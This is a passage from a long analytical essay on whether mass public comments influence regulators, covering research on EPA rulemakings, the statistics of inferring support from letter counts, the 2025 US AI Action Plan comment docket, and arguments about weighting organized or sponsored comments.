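The link between members of Congress and the agency's decisions is weaker still. The dissertation's *Conclusion* calls the number of congressional allies the only clear predictor of success that a coalition can control. But in the regression tables, each additional ally was associated with a gain of only 0.008 points on the five-point scale, and with a slight loss when Judge-Lord compared each organization with itself. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The Do Not Call rule shows that public comments can change what Congress does about a regulation, but there is little evidence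 that they often do.

These tests covered only letters in the public record, so they would not have counted a phone call from a member of Congress to the head of an agency about mail from constituents.

### Business comments and high-impact rules

Researchers have also studied whose comments influence rules, regardless of how many there are. Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 in *A Bias Towards Business?*. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Businesses also had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters.

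That last finding may reflect the content of the comments more than their number. The 1,700 comments were spread over 30 rules, an average of fewer than 60 per rule, and a business that files one of 60 comments has probably written something specific. Twenty companies that describe twenty different problems with a deadline give an agency far more useful information than 20,000 copies of one letter.

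The result may also depend on the kind of rule. Judge-Lord found no advantage for business coalitions, but his sample leaned toward rules that had attracted a lot of public attention. Businesses may do best on rules that get little. His sample was also small, so he could have missed a real advantage.

In *When Will They Listen?*, Stuart Shapiro of Rutgers University examined 12 regulations from seven agencies, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million. The study was published by the Mercatus Center, a research center that is generally skeptical of regulation. Shapiro listed all 708 issues that commenters raised and recorded whether the agency made a change in response to each.

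| Type of comment | Share on which the agency agreed to a change |
|---|---|
| All issues | 42% |
| Requests for clearer wording | 54% |
| Requests for a change of substance | 38% |
| Economic arguments | 29% |
| Legal arguments | 14% |

Agencies were no more likely to agree when several commenters raised an issue than when only one did, but they tended to write a longer reply. Legal objections got the longest replies and the fewest changes. An agency that has decided to keep a provision has to explain its decision carefully to survive a lawsuit, so a long reply may mean that the agency has rejected the objection.

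Counting issues doesn't distinguish a few commenters from many. An issue that two trade associations raised and one that 200,000 people raised would both count as issues with multiple commenters. Shapiro's result is good evidence that repeating a point a few times doesn't help, but it is weaker evidence about whether large numbers of letters do.

### The 2026 audit of EPA rules

Fan and Yao tried to measure responsiveness more finely than studies of whole rules do. A long rule may contain hundreds of obligations, such as a deadline, a pollution threshold or a duty to keep records. A commenter usually cares about only a few of them. If the agency changes 50 others and leaves those few alone, a study of the whole rule could mistake the changes for a response to the comment.

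Fan and Yao chose 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, favoring ones that had drawn a lot of attention, and analyzed 70,075 comments. A language model identified the obligations in each proposed rule and judged which comments addressed which obligations. Software then compared each obligation with the final text to see whether the EPA had kept it, reworded it, changed its substance or dropped it. Fan and Yao checked samples of this work by hand without seeing the software's answers. The language model had matched comments to obligations well, but the software was poor at telling a change of wording from a change of substance. The two main results below don't depend on that distinction.

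Commenters had addressed only 684 of the 12,243 obligations found in 29 of the rulemakings. The EPA revised 69.0% of those that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest.

Differences between rules could produce this pattern even if the number of comments had no effect. Suppose the EPA is unsure about one rule and revises 80% of its obligations, but is confident about another and revises 40%, regardless of the comments on either. If most comments are about the first rule, obligations with many comments will be revised more often overall.

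Fan and Yao therefore compared obligations within the same rulemaking. The odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for obligations with many comments, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the comments might have made revision much more likely, had no effect, or made it slightly less likely. The estimate is based on only 168 obligations with five or more commenters.

They also asked whether it mattered which side the commenters took. The EPA revised 62.3% of obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3% of those that at least one supported, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the agency had been counting votes, it would probably have revised the opposed obligations more often. This test is fairly rough, because some obligations had both supporters and opponents, and a revision could have favored either side.

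Going by Fan and Yao's totals, at least 89% of the obligations the EPA revised were ones that no commenter in the study had addressed. The agency evidently had other reasons to revise them, such as second thoughts among its staff or a review by the White House budget office.

That share is probably too high, however. More than half of all EPA comments come only as attachments, which is how law firms and trade associations tend to file, and Fan and Yao recovered the text of only 1,634 attachments for these rulemakings. Industry lawyers may have discussed some of the provisions that appear to have drawn no comment at length in attachments missing from the data.

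### Why the effect is hard to measure

All these studies look at what happened after people chose to comment, and those choices weren't random. Campaigns concentrate on contested rules, which agencies may be more likely to revise anyway, or more determined to defend. Sponsors also have some idea of their chances. If companies pay for campaigns only when they expect to win, their campaigns will look more effective than they are. Campaigns that advocacy groups run to keep up their members' morale during a losing fight will look useless, or even harmful.

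An agency can also prompt a comment campaign itself. Reason, a libertarian magazine, cites a New York Times report that Obama's EPA encouraged friendly groups to send it large numbers of supportive comments. A researcher who concluded that such comments helped a rule pass easily would have cause and effect at least partly backward.

Even when a change matches a commenter's request, that is weak evidence that the comment caused it, because proposed rules change so much. Leahey reports the extent in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*. Someone who asks for ten changes to a rule that would change anyway will probably get a few of them.

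For more precise evidence, Dwidar and Thomas (2024) use plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of the language that interest groups suggest ends up in final rules. If an agency copies an unusual sentence from a comment, the comment probably had some influence. But the method can't detect ideas that the agency reworded, or comments that persuaded it to leave a provision unchanged.

Comparing the proposal with the final rule also misses anything that happened before the proposal came out. Holm and Goodwin note that earlier research has found that well-resourced groups have extensive influence at that stage. Suppose an agency plans to limit a pollutant to 10 units. A company meets officials privately, and the agency proposes 15. Environmental groups then send 100,000 letters asking for 10, and the final limit is 14. The comparison would show the 1-unit reduction after the letters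 but miss the company's 5-unit increase, 4 units of which remained in the final rule.

An agency can also make comments look more influential than they were. Shapiro has suggested that agencies sometimes "over-propose", asking for more than they want so that they can appear responsive later. For example, an agency that always wanted a limit of 15 might propose 10 and then raise it to 15 when industry complains. The industry's comments would seem to have raised the limit by 5 units, even though they had no effect on it.

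The influence of mass comments can also be hard to see because officials anticipate them. If officials expect a million angry letters about a weak rule, they may write a stronger one to begin with. Judge-Lord found some sign of this in rules that already discussed environmental justice, the question of whether pollution falls hardest on poor and minority communities. Agencies were less likely to change that discussion when a rule had drawn more comments, possibly because they had prepared for the scrutiny.

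### What 20,000 letters can show

An official may still want to gauge public opinion from a large number of letters, but that requires facts the letters don't contain.

Suppose an organizer contacts 500,000 people and 20,000 of them write in support of its position. To keep things simple, assume that all the letters are genuine and that nobody writes unless they agree. Then

letters = people contacted × share who agree × share of those who write.

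The official knows the number of letters. Even if the organizer also reveals how many people it contacted, two unknowns remain, and very different values of them could produce the same number of letters.

| Share who agree | People who agree | Share of them who write | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 150,000 | 13.3% | 20,000 |
| 70% | 350,000 | 5.7% | 20,000 |

A large majority could support the campaign or oppose it. The official can be sure only that at least 4% of the people contacted agree, since 20,000 of them wrote. CiviClick's chief executive gave similar numbers for the campaign against Southern California's gas heater rules, so even if every email was genuine, the air district could not have inferred majority support from them.

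An official who doesn't know how many people the company contacted knows even less. If it contacted 40,000 people, 20,000 letters would prove that at least half of them agreed, but if it contacted five million, the same letters would prove only that at least 0.4% did.

The official could estimate total support from the number of comments if they knew what share of supporters write, but that share is difficult to find out. If 8% of supporters had written, there would be 250,000 supporters, or half of those contacted. At 6%, supporters would make up 67% of those contacted, and at 10%, they would make up 40%. A small error in the assumed rate could therefore make a majority look like a minority. Rates from other campaigns are a poor substitute because people write more often when the form is easier or the subject affects them more directly.

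Letters from opponents don't solve the problem either. Suppose opponents contact the same 500,000 people and get 10,000 letters. The official now has twice as many letters in favor as against, but it's possible that only 30% of the people contacted are in favor, and that 13.3% of supporters wrote compared with 2.9% of opponents. People who stand to lose something are often quicker to write than people who stand to gain a little.

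A random sample avoids all this, because the official decides whom to ask. If 400 people chosen at random from the 500,000 answer a neutral question, the result will usually be within about five percentage points of the truth. That is enough to tell 30% from 70%, and it takes one-fiftieth as many responses as the campaign produced. Some people won't answer, though, and they may differ from those who do. The sample would also describe only the people on the organizer's list, who may be unusually sympathetic, so an official who wants to know what the whole city thinks has to sample from all its residents.

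The letters may still contain something a survey would miss, such as a problem that nobody at the agency had thought to ask about.

### Why a full room says more about intensity

Attendance at a hearing is better evidence than a letter that someone cares, but it is worse evidence of how many people agree.

Suppose again that 30% of the 500,000 people support a proposal and 70% oppose it. If one in 500 supporters and one in 3,500 opponents care enough to give up an evening, 300 supporters and 100 opponents will turn up. Attendees will favor the proposal three to one, although the public opposes it by more than two to one.

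The official has learned that 300 people thought the proposal worth an evening of their time. That could be important, for example if the proposal would put them out of work, and a survey that weighted every answer equally would not show it. But the more effort it takes to comment, the fewer people do it, and the less typical they are of everyone else.

Some people also give up more than others to attend the same evening meeting. A retired person who lives near city hall gives up less than a nurse who would have to swap a shift. Free transport or a paid day off makes attending easier.

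Judge-Lord adds that an organization that spends heavily to find supporters shows that it is serious and could make trouble later. If supporters are easy to find, it can get the same number of letters for much less money. An official would need to know what the campaign cost to tell whether the cause is popular or just well funded.

### Do elected councils respond more?

Council members need votes and rarely have to defend their reasoning in court, so they have more incentive than federal agencies to pay attention to the number of comments.

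The evidence is thin, however. None of the studies above compares councils with agencies, and Judge-Lord's work on legislators covers members of Congress writing to agencies, not casting their own votes. The closest evidence comes from state legislatures, where Wen and colleagues found that the presence of a user campaign was associated with faster and stricter laws, but the number of signatures was not.

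Individual cases give mixed evidence. New York postponed its cap on Uber's cars in 2015 after an email campaign, while Austin's council rejected rules backed by Uber and Lyft despite a large petition. Southern California's air district, which rejected the gas heater rules, is a regulator, but most of its board members are local elected officials. No one has separated the effect of the messages in any of these cases from the effect of everything else the officials heard.

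Councils are also harder to study than federal agencies. An agency leaves a proposal, a docket, a written response and a final rule, which researchers can compare line by line. A council member may get 500 emails, talk to someone in a corridor and change one word of an amendment without recording why. Even if the number of letters members received from their own districts predicted their votes, that wouldn't show that the letters changed those votes. Members whose districts send many letters against a proposal probably have more voters who dislike it, and may well have known that already.

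## Who comments on AI policy and what governments take up

In early 2025 the White House issued a request for information (RFI) asking the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. An RFI produces no final rule, so researchers can't compare a proposal with the final text, as they can with environmental rules. But this RFI is unusually easy to follow because the White House published the comments in April and the plan in July. Several groups of researchers then analyzed them.

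### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

An executive order from January 2025 gave the administration 180 days to write the plan. The Office of Science and Technology Policy took comments from February 6 to March 15. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the federal web page that holds the comments, the plan's purpose was to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep burdensome requirements from hampering companies. People who wanted more rules for AI again had to dispute the premise of the request for comments.

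The page lists 10,068 responses. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a science and technology policy think tank, used AI to sort them. In *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), it reported that 9,313, or about 93%, came from individuals. About 95% of these concerned AI and copyright, and many discussed the effects on artists. IFP judged more than 90% of the individual comments to be extremely short, non-substantive and negative. Around 40% were anonymous or carried an obvious pseudonym, so nobody could ask those people whether they had sent them.

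The other 755 comments came from organizations. IFP picked out 721 of them as most likely to contain policy ideas and compiled a database of 4,784 recommendations. The database includes 1,129 recommendations on infrastructure, 605 on gathering evidence of AI's risks and 194 on export controls. Some recommendations are counted under more than one topic.

Individuals therefore sent about 12 comments for every one from an organization, but IFP found most of its policy ideas in the smaller group.

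### What counted as substantive

A second analysis of the same comments reached a very different conclusion about those from individuals. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model to screen all 10,068. They told it to keep any comment with "a substantive opinion on AI policy" and to discard those that were unserious, off-topic or too vague. It discarded 485, whereas IFP's figure implies that at least 8,380 individual comments lacked substance, about 17 times as many.

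The two groups were looking for different things. If an illustrator wrote that AI companies stole her work and should pay for it, the Harvard researchers would keep her comment because it is an opinion on AI policy. IFP, which wanted ideas that officials could use, would probably call it non-substantive because it doesn't say which agency should do what. An official who heard only that 90% of the comments had no substance could easily miss that nearly all of them made the same complaint.

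The Harvard filter oddly discarded the comment "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" The comment is brief, but it makes a clearer request than many complaints about theft, and data centers became a large part of the plan.

Neither analysis gives officials much reason to trust an AI model's sorting without checking it. Carvão and colleagues ran an initial test with a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed about 99% of the time on what kind of institution had written a comment, and about 85% of the time on its general outlook, such as whether it put speed or safety first. But two models can misread a comment in the same way, so agreement doesn't establish accuracy. The researchers also corrected a few errors by hand, including one where the model had attributed a Microsoft engineer's personal opinion to Microsoft.

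Carvão and colleagues put individuals in a "civil society" group of 9,318 comments, along with universities, advocacy groups, trade associations and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase. Individuals made up roughly 95% of that group and mostly wrote about copyright. Yet the paper's account of what civil society wanted comes mostly from a close reading of comments from 11 universities, advocacy groups and think tanks, which wrote about bias audits, civil liberties and democratic oversight. Carvão and colleagues also call the comments "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", which they can't be, because people chose whether to write and most of those who did had the same grievance.

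### Was there a copyright campaign?

When thousands of people answer a broad question about AI by writing about copyright, something has probably drawn their attention to that issue. It could have been an organizer, but it could also have been the news or other artists on social media.

Commenters appear to have used at least one shared letter. In an appendix, Tran and colleagues print two nearly identical comments, one from an artist in the animation industry and the other from the owner of a small business with clients in entertainment. Both writers introduce themselves as "an everyday American" and accuse OpenAI and Google of seeking "special carve outs in copyright law". *Comment on Request for Information* (Szymczak, 2025), which an illustrator filed on the last day, closely matches the second comment and may be the same document. It asks the government to ensure that creators can decide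 whether AI systems use their work, to encourage a market in licenses, and to make companies disclose what they trained their systems on.

Somebody may have drafted one version for employees and another for business owners, or one artist may have adapted another's letter. Nobody has publicly identified the original author or shown that an organization distributed the letter. The illustrator gave his name and occupation and described his own business, so the borrowed wording is no reason to doubt his sincerity.

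It is also unclear from the published data how many people used the letter. NITRD removed "duplicative" submissions before it posted the comments, so exact copies may be missing. Tran and colleagues, who were studying longer comments, dropped everything under two pages and then looked for pairs that were more than 90% alike. They found 47 such pairs across all the proceedings they studied. This method would have missed a copy in which someone had replaced a third of the letter with their own story. They describe 2,024 of the short comments they dropped as "form comments", but this may only mean that people typed them into a web form.

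The evidence shows that these comments shared a template, but it neither establishes nor rules out a large campaign. Nothing public suggests that anyone filed them under false names.

The organizations representing artists coordinated much more openly. Ten music and performers' groups signed a single filing, which RIAA (2025), the record companies' trade association, has posted. The signers included unions such as SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, which often negotiates against media companies. More than 400 people in entertainment, among them Paul McCartney and Cate Blanchett, signed an open letter to the White House, according to The A.V. Club's *Hundreds of entertainers sign open letter calling for AI copyright protection*. The joint statement on the petition page *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google* cites 2.3 million American jobs in arts and entertainment.

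Two other filings, from the Copyright Alliance (2025) and the Digital Media Licensing Association (DMLA, 2025), open with nearly identical long sentences. They may share an author, but this is weak evidence because each group only thanks the government and describes the request in that sentence, and lawyers often copy such openings.

### What the companies asked for

The technology companies had different priorities. Carvão and colleagues read 45 submissions closely, including those of 16 large technology companies. OpenAI, Meta, Google and several venture capital firms wanted federal policy to override state AI laws, and OpenAI warned against a "patchwork of regulations". Amazon asked for investment in power plants and transmission lines. Microsoft wanted the government to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) properly, because its standards help customers trust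 AI.

Anthropic took a different position from most of the others. It wanted tighter export controls, and it wanted the government to require tests of powerful models if there was evidence that they threatened national security. Meta opposed controls on exporting open models, which anyone can download, so officials could not have satisfied the whole industry.

Many of the biggest companies commented on copyright together through a coalition called AI Progress (2025). Its comment lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Midjourney, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. The coalition asked the government to affirm that training AI on publicly available works is fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. It also asked officials to reject a compulsory licensing scheme and to stop governments from forcing companies to disclose their training data.

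These requests are almost the reverse of those in the illustrator's letter. Both the illustrator and the companies told officials fairly precisely what they wanted, but the companies' filing contained more arguments that a government lawyer could use. The filing cited court decisions on fair use, including one that allowed Google to digitize millions of books for a search tool. The companies also objected that compulsory licensing would be impractical because somebody would have to work out payments for billions of works, many of them anonymous.

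The comment's file name in the docket is "Avoq", the name of a Washington public affairs firm, which suggests that the firm submitted it. Searching file names for the coalition would not have turned up the comment, but its first page lists the coalition's members. The child-safety coalition that OpenAI funded in 2026 was much less open on its website.

### What the plan contained

The White House released the 28-page advisory plan on July 23, 2025. It does not have the force of law. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with the 755 comments from organizations. The table combines the IAPP's findings with the companies' requests.

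| Request or idea | Who raised it | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| AI education and retraining | Many organizations, including Amazon, Google and Carnegie Mellon University | Yes |
| More data centers and energy | Many organizations | Yes, with faster permits than commenters had suggested |
| Federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Meta, Google, venture capital firms | Partly, through limits on federal funding |
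| Action against "woke AI" | A few organizations | Yes, as a top priority |
| Stronger copyright protection | Nearly all individuals, creative industries | No |
| Confirmation that AI training is fair use | AI Progress | No |
| A national privacy law | Many organizations | No |
| Safeguards for high-risk uses of AI | Many organizations, including some that favored light regulation | No |

As with federal rules, a match between a comment and the policy doesn't show that the comment had any effect. The administration had promised to remove barriers to AI before it asked for public comment, and it was already promoting data centers. It would probably have included them even if no company had commented.

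Under the plan, federal agencies were to consider limiting AI-related funding to states whose AI rules might make the money less effective. The IAPP lists this among the ideas that departed from the main themes in the comments. But Carvão and colleagues found that several of the most powerful companies had asked for something stronger, so an idea that was rare among the 755 organizations could still have the support of OpenAI, Meta and Google. The White House had also backed an unsuccessful attempt in Congress to suspend state AI laws, so the companies may have been asking for something it already wanted, or may have persuaded it earlier by other means.

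The plan did not mention copyright, but President Trump discussed it when he launched the plan. According to Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025), he said that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every article their systems learned from, and that people had told him this view would be unpopular. The companies got the president's support in a speech but not the written affirmation they had requested. He had evidently heard that many people disagreed, though not necessarily from the docket.

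When the White House published the comments in April, its statement quoted Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office, who said that their "huge volume" reflected Americans' deep interest in AI and highlighted the importance of the plan. The statement listed topics such as chip manufacturing, workforce training and scientific research, but it left out copyright, the subject of most of the comments.

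### Artists keep organizing

In September 2025, the science office made its next broad request for comment on AI, asking which federal rules were holding the technology back. The Trichordist's *Artist Rights Are Innovation, Too!* (2025), a post on a blog about artists' rights, urged creators to comment before the October 27 deadline. It told them they needed no legal training and should speak from their own experience. It suggested topics such as how unauthorized use affected their work and what would make a way to opt out meaningful.

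The Authors Guild (2025), which represents writers, filed its own comment on the last day. It argued in much of the filing that copyright was not a barrier to AI.

In California, artists' groups backed AB 412, the AI Copyright Transparency Act, which had passed the state assembly by July 2025. Its sponsors included SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild, the National Association of Voice Actors and the Concept Art Association, according to a petition update (Igelsrud, 2025). Before a hearing that December, the Concept Art Association (2025) asked supporters to "overwhelm the mic with 15 second comments" and promised detailed instructions to those who signed up.

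The blind federation used the same technique to support robotaxis, with its 20- to 30-second speeches, but the association used it against technology companies. The association organized openly and was a named sponsor of the bill, so this wasn't astroturfing.

These efforts show that artists' groups could organize a wave of comments, but not that they organized the one in March 2025.

### Who supplies the evidence

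Companies might dominate a consultation even if they submitted few of the comments, as long as theirs contained most of the technical information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls it "information capture" when a well-funded participant submits so much complex material that it gains an advantage over everyone else. AI policy seems especially open to this because the companies know the most about their own systems.

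Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in 40 federal proceedings on AI, including proposed rules and requests for information. They started with 13,698 comments and had 2,664 left after dropping short comments, duplicates and unreadable files. Companies were the largest group, with 709 of the remaining comments. The researchers used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared comments of the same length.

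| Commenter | Estimated citations in a comment of typical length | Main difference from companies |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 2.5 | Fewer sources of every kind |
| Company | 4.0 | |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | Over three times as many legal sources |
| Government body | 8.6 | Over three times as many government sources |
| Civil society group | 9.3 | Two to three times as many of every kind |
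| University | 9.6 | About eight times as many research articles |

The differences among the last four groups could be due to chance, but companies clearly cited less than any of them. Companies also cited websites about six times as often as research articles. Tran and colleagues therefore say their results complicate a simple story of industry capture. If companies were using public comments to overwhelm agencies with technical evidence, they should have cited more of it than universities and advocacy groups did.

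The paper also tested whether companies mainly cited themselves. More than half of all commenters cited their own organization's work at least once, and companies were not unusual in this. Just 38 organizations, including 13 civil society groups, 10 companies and 9 universities, accounted for 55% of these self-citations. However, 64% of companies' citations to their own research papers were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

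These findings are only partly reassuring about one way companies might gain control. Comparing comments of equal length shows how densely people cite, not how much material they send in total. A company can also give an agency valuable information without citing anything, by describing its own costs or how its system works. And some of the legal work comes from trade associations, which Tran and colleagues counted separately. The researchers suggest that companies write informally while their associations do the legal work.

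Tran and colleagues note that companies can also reach officials through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, where the industry has an enormous advantage over the other groups. A company that can meet with officials has less need to put its best evidence in a public comment.

The term "honest brokers" in the paper's title comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who uses it for experts who widen a policymaker's choices, in contrast to "issue advocates", who try to narrow them. The paper classifies civil society groups as honest brokers because they cited many kinds of sources. That goes too far, since the data don't include what any comment recommended, and an advocacy group can cite many kinds of sources in support of one position.

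### How three governments used comments on AI

As with the Action Plan, the results of other AI consultations were hard to trace back to the comments. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares how Australia, Colombia and the United States asked the public about AI in 2023 and 2024. In the US case, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, asked for comments on AI models that anyone can download and modify.

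| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to comment | Two months | Five weeks | Nine days |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of published responses | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% |
| What the government reported | What it heard and what it would do | That it had listened | That comments had improved the plan |

The US agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most commenters answered only a few. An official said in a speech that the agency had "listened to concerns" but didn't say what they were. In its final report, the agency said it had sought comments but didn't show how they had affected its conclusions.

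Colombia's science ministry released its final plan six days after comments closed. It kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify any changes that came from the public. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno by email that its staff had carefully analyzed the comments and included relevant ones. Six days may have been enough to read the 73 responses, but it left very little time to reconsider the plan.

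Australia's government did the most to gather and respond to public comments. It held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and a series of smaller meetings, then published a report that linked public concerns to planned actions. It responded to suggestions from Salesforce, a large software company, and from an anonymous individual. It also set up a temporary group of experts to help design safeguards, after submissions called for specialized oversight.

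Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems a little harsh on Australia, which documented at least one action that followed from the comments. It may also be too confident about Colombia and the United States, since officials can use a suggestion without recording its source. But commenters in those two countries had no way to tell whether their comments had made any difference.

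The researchers also criticize all three governments for hearing from far less than 1% of their populations. Who responded matters more than how few did. In Colombia, 42 of the 73 responses came from academics and only three from civil society organizations.

### Numbers and usable detail

Copyright dominated the Action Plan docket by number of comments, but the plan left it out. Something similar happened in Britain. The government consulted from December 2024 to February 2025 on how copyright law should treat AI training, and 88% of respondents wanted companies to need a license in all cases, according to *Dream machine* (2026). Almost ten months after the consultation closed, the government published a progress report that contained no decision. The delay doesn't mean it rejected the majority's view, but such a large majority did not lead to a quick decision.

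A commenter can also dominate a docket by supplying detail that officials can use. A usable recommendation specifies an action and, ideally, which agency should take it and under what authority. Snowflake, a data company, asked the government to identify at least 50 high-impact datasets and open them to researchers, a request that staff could copy directly into a draft. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators that Tran and colleagues cite, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

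By that measure, organizations dominated the Action Plan docket, with thousands of specific recommendations from a few hundred submissions. But detail wasn't enough either, because the plan left out privacy and high-risk uses of AI, even though many organizations had made detailed recommendations on both. Lawyers, trade associations and unions also argued the copyright side's case, so the brevity of thousands of artists' comments can't explain why it failed.

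The administration's existing aims explain more of the result than the number of comments or their detail. It wanted faster AI development, so it had the most use for comments that explained how to speed it up. An energy company that named the permit slowing down a power line could help with that in a way that a privacy group with an equally precise proposal could not. Detailed comments probably had the best chance of influence when they addressed the specifics of policies the administration already favored.

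## What weight organized comments deserve

Thousands of people complained to the White House about AI and copyright, but the AI Action Plan did not mention copyright. We can't tell from data on comments whether officials should have given those people more weight. Four arguments come up in most disputes about how much weight comments deserve. Here we assume that every sender is real and agreed to the comment, which settles two of the five questions for assessing a comment.

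### Comments are evidence, not votes

1. Officials writing a rule should reach the decision that the facts, the law and good reasons support.
2. A comment helps them by supplying a fact or argument they lack.
3. A second copy of a comment supplies nothing that the first didn't.
4. So a thousand copies deserve no more weight than one.

Courts accept that the number of comments on each side doesn't decide a rule. A federal appeals court wrote in 1987 that commenters in the majority do not prevail "by sheer weight of numbers". In *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs*, Herz (2021) asks what mass comments add if agencies read comments but don't count them. In the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, Reeve Bull of the Administrative Conference observed that people tend to think of a comment as a vote, while agencies mostly want information.

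The best-known objection comes from Nina Mendelson, a law professor at the University of Michigan. Congress leaves agencies many questions that data can't answer, such as how much health risk is tolerable. Mendelson argues in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* (2011) that the public's preferences are relevant to these questions. If she is right, a second letter with identical wording still adds something, because it shows that a second person holds the view.

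One of her examples is a 2002 proposal to allow jet skis in two parts of Assateague Island National Seashore, on the Atlantic coast. The National Park Service received about 7,600 comments, of which 7,264 were for a complete ban in the seashore and about 170 were for the proposal. The final rule discussed safety and crowding but never engaged with the demand for a ban, even though no expert can calculate whether a quiet shore matters more than jet-skiing. By contrast, the Department of Agriculture barred irradiated food from the "organic" label and gave consumer preference in the comments as its only reason.

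In *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments*, a 2021 essay in The Regulatory Review, Mendelson adds the question of how much a nearby accessible bathroom matters to a wheelchair user's dignity.

Mendelson also opposes treating comments as votes. She suggests agencies pay special attention when comments are numerous, lean heavily one way, raise issues the law lets the agency consider, make a coherent and persuasive case, and conflict with the agency's plan. In such cases, she suggests the agency look further into what the public wants.

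She praises a 1997 rule on switches for turning off airbags. The agency received 700 comments, 600 of them from the general public. Almost all of those 600 wanted switches to be available to anyone. The agency thought these commenters misjudged the danger, so it held focus groups, then sharply restricted the switches and started a campaign to explain the risks.

The most detailed reply to Mendelson is from Farina, Newhart and Heidt (2013), in *Rulemaking vs. Democracy*. They distinguish four kinds of preference:

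- *spontaneous*: a quick reaction from someone who hasn't looked into the issue
- *group-framed*: a view formed on information from an organization the person identifies with
- *informed*: a view formed after considering accurate facts and both sides' arguments
- *adaptive*: an informed view adjusted to what is workable and what other people want

An election counts all four kinds of preference equally. Rulemaking requires reasons, so Farina and colleagues think it should value only informed and adaptive preferences, whereas mass comments mostly express group-framed ones. People may change their minds when they learn more. In one experiment, most participants wanted to cut foreign aid until they learned what share of the budget it took, and then most wanted to increase it.

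Even the total number of comments can mislead, because one person can send many. The political scientist Stuart Shulman found that people who sent more than one form comment accounted for over half the emails on two proposals, one about mercury pollution and one about polar bears. At least one person sent more than 300.

An agency can fix the problem of repeat senders by counting people instead of emails. Commenters' ignorance is a better reason for caution, but the airbag case shows that agencies shouldn't ignore people because of it. The agency in that case learned what worried them and responded to those worries without giving them what they asked for. Mendelson (2013), in *Should Mass Comments Count?*, asks agencies to commit to at least a brief response, which seems little to ask of agencies that invited the public's views.

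Agencies could instead stop asking people for their preferences. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Public Needs a Voice in Policy*, Bill Funk argues that agencies won't respond to comments as political pressure, and that people who want influence should support organized groups. The Center has also published the other side, reprinting Mendelson's 2021 essay. Mendelson accepts that telling people plainly that their preferences won't count would at least be honest. But the agency would still have to decide about the jet skis, and it would know less about what the public wanted.

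The case against counting comments is much weaker in a city council. Farina and colleagues think it entirely proper for an agency's political leaders to respond to pressure from mass comments, because in electoral politics people's preferences count however they were formed. The same reasoning applies to elected council members, even when the constituents who write have heard only one side.

### Organizing is how most people take part

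Companies that get their customers to write can say that everyone else does the same:

1. Few people comment on a proposal unless an organization tells them about it and makes it easy.
2. Officials should listen to people organized by unions and environmental groups.
3. A company that openly asks its customers to write is doing the same thing.
4. So officials should give the customers' comments the same weight.

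Judge-Lord (2021, *Why Do Agencies (Sometimes) Get So Much Mail?*) found that most public comments are part of organized campaigns, and compares them to signatures on a petition. Michael Halpern of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that runs such campaigns, writes that someone willing to send a form comment may later get more involved by speaking at a hearing or offering expertise (Halpern 2014, *Comments on Rulemaking vs. Democracy*).

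Mendelson points out that most form letters carry the sender's name, so people are likely to send one only if it roughly matches their view. Companies pay professionals to write their comments, and nobody treats those as insincere.

The comparison between a company and a union is harder to defend. Uber's customers gave it their phone numbers to get rides, and they have no vote on what it tells the government. Union members can elect their leaders, and people usually join an environmental group because they share its aims. A company can also threaten to withdraw its service, as Uber and Lyft did in Austin, and its opponents lack the customer contact list they would need to send a reply.

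Companies usually have more money too. A 1977 Senate report, which Farina and colleagues cite, found that regulated industries spent 10 to 100 times as much on rulemaking as public interest groups did. That figure is old, and it covers much more than comment campaigns.

But unions and advocacy groups have some of the same advantages. Some workers belong to a union mainly because of where they work. Many donors to national environmental groups have no say in the groups' campaigns, and Farina and colleagues note that these groups' appeals often present only one side of an issue and include a "Donate Now" button. An official who discounts comments from Uber's riders because an interested organization chose what they read would have to discount comments from many Sierra Club supporters too.

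It makes sense to apply the same tests to every organizer: how many people it asked to comment, what they would have lost by saying no, and whether anyone else could have reached them. Uber's drivers, for example, had more to lose by refusing than its riders did. The answers affect how much a count of letters shows, but not whether a rider's story about getting home at 2 a.m. is true.

Judge-Lord is concerned instead with who gains from a campaign. Mass comments can bring in people officials rarely hear from, or they can make a powerful group's position look popular. Officials have already heard from a company with a dozen lobbyists, so its customers' letters may add less than letters from a group with no other access. However, the customers themselves may never have spoken to an official before.

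### The wrong is secrecy, not sponsorship

1. Officials can allow for a sponsor's interest if they know about it.
2. A hidden sponsor prevents them from doing so.
3. An open sponsor deceives nobody and may help people speak who otherwise couldn't.
4. So officials should object to secret sponsorship, not to sponsorship itself.

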